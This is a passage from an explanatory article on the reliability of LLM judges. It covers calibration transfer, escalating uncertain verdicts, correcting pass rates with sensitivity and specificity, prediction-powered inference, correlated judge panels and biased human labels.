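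*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested whether a formula fitted on one task works on another. In the main experiment, shown in the table, eight small judges estimated the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, including maths, code and summaries. Using each domain's formula in the other seven gave 448 transfers, and further runs with other judges and answers brought the total to 1,176.

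| Formula | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | One other domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | One other domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Using sixteen labels from the new task was the safest choice, but a temperature borrowed from another task did almost as well on average. Before correction, the judges' average Brier score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. The best method lowered it to only about 0.243, so most of the benefit probably came from making extreme probabilities less extreme.

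A correction formula fitted in another domain can hurt stronger judges more than weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an initial score of 0.232. Platt scaling fitted in another domain worsened that score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 labels from the new domain improved it by the same amount. This result covers only one judge, but four other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters also did worse on average with Platt scaling from another domain.

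Similar accuracy on two tasks doesn't make it safe to reuse a judge's probabilities from one on the other. Suppose a judge gives half the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half a 75% chance. On the old task these probabilities are accurate, and half of all answers are correct. On the new task half are also correct, but the 25% group is right 75% of the time and the 75% group is right 25% of the time, so every probability is off by 50 percentage points.

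### How far to trust a human rater's confidence

There is much less evidence about whether people know when their own verdicts are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), annotators and an LLM judge chose which of two stories was more similar to a third, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For the 69 sets of stories where the judge rated its confidence 5, it agreed with 97.0% of the annotators' most confident verdicts and 66.7% of their least confident ones. When the judge rated its confidence 2 or 3, agreement was no better than chance, however confident the annotators were.

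Human confidence was therefore informative only where the judge was also very sure. In other studies, however, Gailit and colleagues' annotators were no less confident about the texts they disagreed on, and Schroeder and colleagues' annotators became more confident after reading GPT-4's suggestions, which may have been wrong.

None of these experiments measured calibration, because the questions had no established right answer. A developer can measure it by asking raters for their confidence as a percentage on test items of known quality and filling in a table like the one above.

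### Passing doubtful cases to a second grader

Confidence is most useful for deciding which verdicts to review. In escalation, a developer accepts a judge's high-confidence verdicts and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model.

The grader in the first table makes 31 errors in 100 verdicts. If the developer escalates every verdict below 90% confidence, a second grader rechecks 50 verdicts, including 21 of the errors. If the second grader is right 90% of the time, 5 errors remain in that half. The 10 errors that the first grader made with 95% confidence also remain, because those verdicts aren't escalated. Accuracy rises from 69% to 85%, and even a perfect second grader could raise it only to 90%.

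Confident errors are hard to avoid when a bias is strong. For example, changing the tone of the better answer flipped about half of the typed decision models' most confident verdicts. Recalibration doesn't help find these errors. Temperature scaling changes the confidence scores but keeps the verdicts in the same order, so the least confident 20% stay the same. Recalibration can also worsen decisions that rely on a fixed threshold. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling from other domains, the share of answers above their 50% threshold fell from 74% to 37%, and the decisions were worse by the cost measure they had set in advance.

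Developers can escalate contradictory verdicts as well as unsure ones. On the relevance task, this would have caught many errors that the models made with over 95% confidence. It misses any bias that persists after a swap, such as a preference for long answers. Developers should also send a random sample of the confident verdicts for review. If 20 of 100 sampled verdicts are wrong, accuracy in that group is about 80%, regardless of the judge's stated confidence, and the developer can raise the threshold or stop relying on it.

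### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

If a developer only needs a system's overall score, it may not be necessary to find the individual errors. Suppose a judge marks answers as pass or fail. Its sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The passes it hands out are a mixture of good answers it rightly passed and bad answers it wrongly passed:

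observed pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true pass rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The table compares two systems using a judge from one of the paper's examples, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70.

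| System | Observed rate | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.667 |
| B, if the judge makes the same errors | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.767 |
| B, if its wordy answers fool the judge more | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.689 |

If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the correction widens the gap between them from 6 points to 10. The raw gap was too small because a judge that passes some bad answers and fails some good ones pulls scores towards a fixed value, which is 0.75 for this judge. It overrates systems whose true pass rate is below 0.75 and underrates those above it.

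In the last row, system B writes long, polished answers, and the judge rejects only 55% of the bad ones. Most of B's lead then disappears. The observed rates are the same in both cases, so determining which row is right requires labels on B's own answers.

The error rates are themselves estimates, which makes the corrected score less certain. If the judge has graded so many answers that the observed rate is practically exact, the remaining variance is

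[(1 − t)² × sp × (1 − sp) / bad + t² × se × (1 − se) / good] / (se + sp − 1)²

where t is the true pass rate, se and sp are sensitivity and specificity, and "bad" and "good" are the numbers of labelled bad and good answers. With 100 of each, system A's corrected score of 0.667 has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels bring the whole interval below 10 points, but the observed rate in it is 0.30, at which this judge's corrected score is zero. For system A, the formula gives about 540 labels.

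Another test of the correction used Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as labels. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The correction is less reliable when a judge is looking for something rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an LLM judge looked for similar items among 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers of scientific papers. In a labelled set, it found 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 others, a specificity of 0.968. If such a judge flagged 5% of a large collection, the corrected rate would be only 2.1%. Three mistakes are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and if that rate were actually 5%, the corrected rate would be zero.

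Statistical correction doesn't work when a judge flags no defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found none in a batch of conversations with a transaction agent, although human reviewers confirmed 23. The correction formula then gives zero or a negative number, so the developer can't use it to estimate how common the problem is.

### When two systems need different error rates

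Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them would cost much less than labeling answers from every new system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this shortcut can fail badly. In one test, Mistral Large judged answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to multiple-choice questions. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen in percentage points.

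| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction, same error rates for both | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++ (explained below) | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of −49 to −19 points that wrongly excluded a Gemma lead. Using separate error rates gave an interval of −64 to +53 points, which allowed for a Gemma lead but was too wide to be useful.

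The failure comes from the formula's denominator, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. A small J magnifies any error in the other numbers. In biology, J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system, along with the difference between them. In maths, however, J was 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance, and the shared correction still produced a clear winner between two almost equal models. Reassuring J values therefore don't justify skipping labels for each system, at least when the systems perform similarly.

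### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference takes a more direct route. It does not need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the division of labour. The judge grades a large set of answers, people label a small part of it, and the difference between the two on that part corrects the judge's average:

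estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled answers

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 answers. On a random 200 of them, it passes 71% and people pass 66%. The estimated human pass rate for the full set is 70% + (66% − 71%) = 65%. This removes the judge's bias, as measured on the 200 answers, while using all 10,000 to reduce noise.

PPI++, a refinement, adjusts how much the judge counts:

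estimate = human rate on labelled answers + weight × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on labelled answers)

With a weight of 1, this is the same formula as before. If the judge's verdicts correlate weakly with the human ones, the best weight is close to zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. A bad judge therefore wastes money but does limited damage to the estimate, unlike in the error-rate correction, where a small J magnifies mistakes. Even so, PPI++ exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology, and its interval of 6 to 24 points narrowly excluded the true lead.

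Prediction-powered inference assumes that the labelled answers are typical of the whole set. Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70 grades a system that is right half the time, but the labels come from an older system that was right a quarter of the time. The judge passes 45% of the old answers, 20 points too many. It passes 60% of the new ones, and subtracting 20 points gives 40% instead of 50%. The error-rate correction would give 50% if the judge makes the same errors on both systems. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but Fiedler's results suggest that error rates may change too. Labelling a fresh random sample of answers from the system under test avoids having to choose between these assumptions.

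### How many labels a judge can save

A developer who is already paying for human labels could use them without a judge. The table shows how many labels it takes to measure system A's pass rate to within 5 points, assuming the same judge and an unlimited supply of its verdicts.

| Method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | about 540 |
| Human labels alone | about 340 |
| PPI++ | about 210 |

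When scoring a single system, the error-rate correction is worse than using the human labels alone unless the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 0.85 before the corrected judge can beat the same number of human labels. The threshold is higher if most answers are good or most are bad. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons were easier.

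The correction can still save money when one set of labels is reused for many systems, but this again requires stable error rates. For a single system, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared the methods and found PPI++ more efficient.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. A project that needs 340 labels without a judge would still need at least 170 with such a judge. This limit matters most to developers of the strongest models, since they have no stronger judge to use.

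### Why five judges may count as one and a half

Using several judges would reduce errors quickly if each made its own mistakes. If they make the same mistakes, extra votes add little. With n judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes they are worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.6 give 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5 effective votes. A hundred such judges would give less than 1.7, because the number of effective votes can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

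Kohli measured this for nine judge models from seven families, on questions about how two sentences relate. Each question had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges together provided 2.18 effective votes. The first five alone provided 1.96.

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
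|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates reached about 94% accuracy. All nine real judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, so unanimity is a poor reason to skip human review.

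The comparison with the best judge somewhat understates the value of panels, since a developer needs labels to find out which judge is best. The average panel member scored about 67.5% on MNLI, so voting gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random. Kohli also chose many questions on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that narrowly lost the human vote.

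Panels can also outperform their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labels product data for online shops, used a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The panel outperformed every individual judge, even though correlated errors reduced its 21 votes to about 2.6 effective votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a judge from a new family helps more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

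### Debate, and separating quality from shared bias

Judges can debate a verdict instead of voting on it. Feng and colleagues compared both methods by how often a verdict changed when the answers swapped places. A panel of three strong models was inconsistent on 6.7% of easy comparisons, slightly less than its best member's 7.2%. Three weaker models improved more, from 13.3% to 11.6%.

Debate between copies of one model usually increased inconsistency. With Qwen3-4B, inconsistency rose from 12.9% to 33.4% on easy comparisons and from 38.6% to 65.1% on hard ones. With Qwen3-30B, it rose on easy comparisons but fell from 64.9% to 51.8% on hard ones. That improvement is doubtful, because the same model was inconsistent on only 41.3% of hard comparisons in the paper's main experiment. Copies of a model add no new knowledge, but debate between them can change a correct verdict to a wrong one.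 The experiment doesn't show how often this happened, because it measured consistency rather than accuracy.

A statistical alternative is to estimate the errors that judges share and remove them. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this without human labels by treating each judge's score as a mixture of true quality, biases that several judges share, and the judge's own noise. If some judges' scores rise together on long answers, for instance, the method can attribute that pattern to a shared bias and give it less weight.

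On six sets of scored answers, CARE had a smaller error than every simpler method. Its largest improvement was 26.8% over majority voting, though a plain average of the scores achieved most of that, and CARE improved on the average by 9%. CARE was also the most accurate method on five of six datasets with yes-or-no or preference labels, but on one of these datasets the weaker of its two versions scored 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a simple majority. It also resisted some crude tricks. When an "answer" was just the words "Thought process:", a majority of judges accepted it 67% of the time, while one version of CARE never did.

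CARE's weak point is how it identifies which shared pattern in the judges' scores represents quality. By default, it uses the pattern that explains most of the agreement between judges. If all the judges reward length more than correctness, CARE could treat length as quality and make the bias worse. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings, so a developer who doubts the judges still needs some of those ratings.

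### When the human labels are biased

All corrections that use human labels assume the labels are correct, so the raters' mistakes carry over into the corrected score. Suppose 80% of answers are good and a judge grades every one correctly, while human raters mislabel one answer in ten at random. The raters will call 74% of the answers good (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and the correction will lower the judge's accurate 80% to 74%.

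Biases that human raters share do more damage than independent errors, because adding raters doesn't average them out. For example, Hosking and colleagues suggest that raters are more likely to believe a claim when it is stated confidently. Suppose 25% of a system's confidently worded answers contain a factual error and an LLM judge catches them all, but crowdworkers notice errors in only 5% of the answers. Prediction-powered inference with the crowdworkers' labels would change the judge's accurate estimate of 25% to about 5%, and a large set of labels would make the confidence interval around that wrong estimate narrow.

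Even careful people may not give stable labels. Feng and colleagues found that human verdicts conflicted on about a third of hard pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. Different people saw each order, so this rate combines the effect of order with ordinary disagreement between people.

Whether a judge's preference counts as a bias can also depend on which labels the judge is compared with. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, removing a judge's preference for length helped on LLMBar, where the human labels don't share that preference. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, human scores rise with length, and after the same correction the method found 43% of the best summaries, down from 52%. The scores alone can't show whether the longer summaries were really better or the raters had the same bias as the judge.

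The right labels therefore depend on what the developer wants to know. Users' votes are fine for predicting what users will choose, but measuring correctness requires answers that someone can check, such as programs with thorough tests, texts with planted errors, or claims that specialists have compared with their sources.

The same arithmetic works on human raters. Because specialists' labels are expensive, a developer can have crowdworkers label 2,000 answers and specialists recheck a random 200. The developer then uses the average difference between the two groups' labels on those 200 to correct the crowdworkers' average on all 2,000. Any mistakes the specialists make still affect the corrected average.
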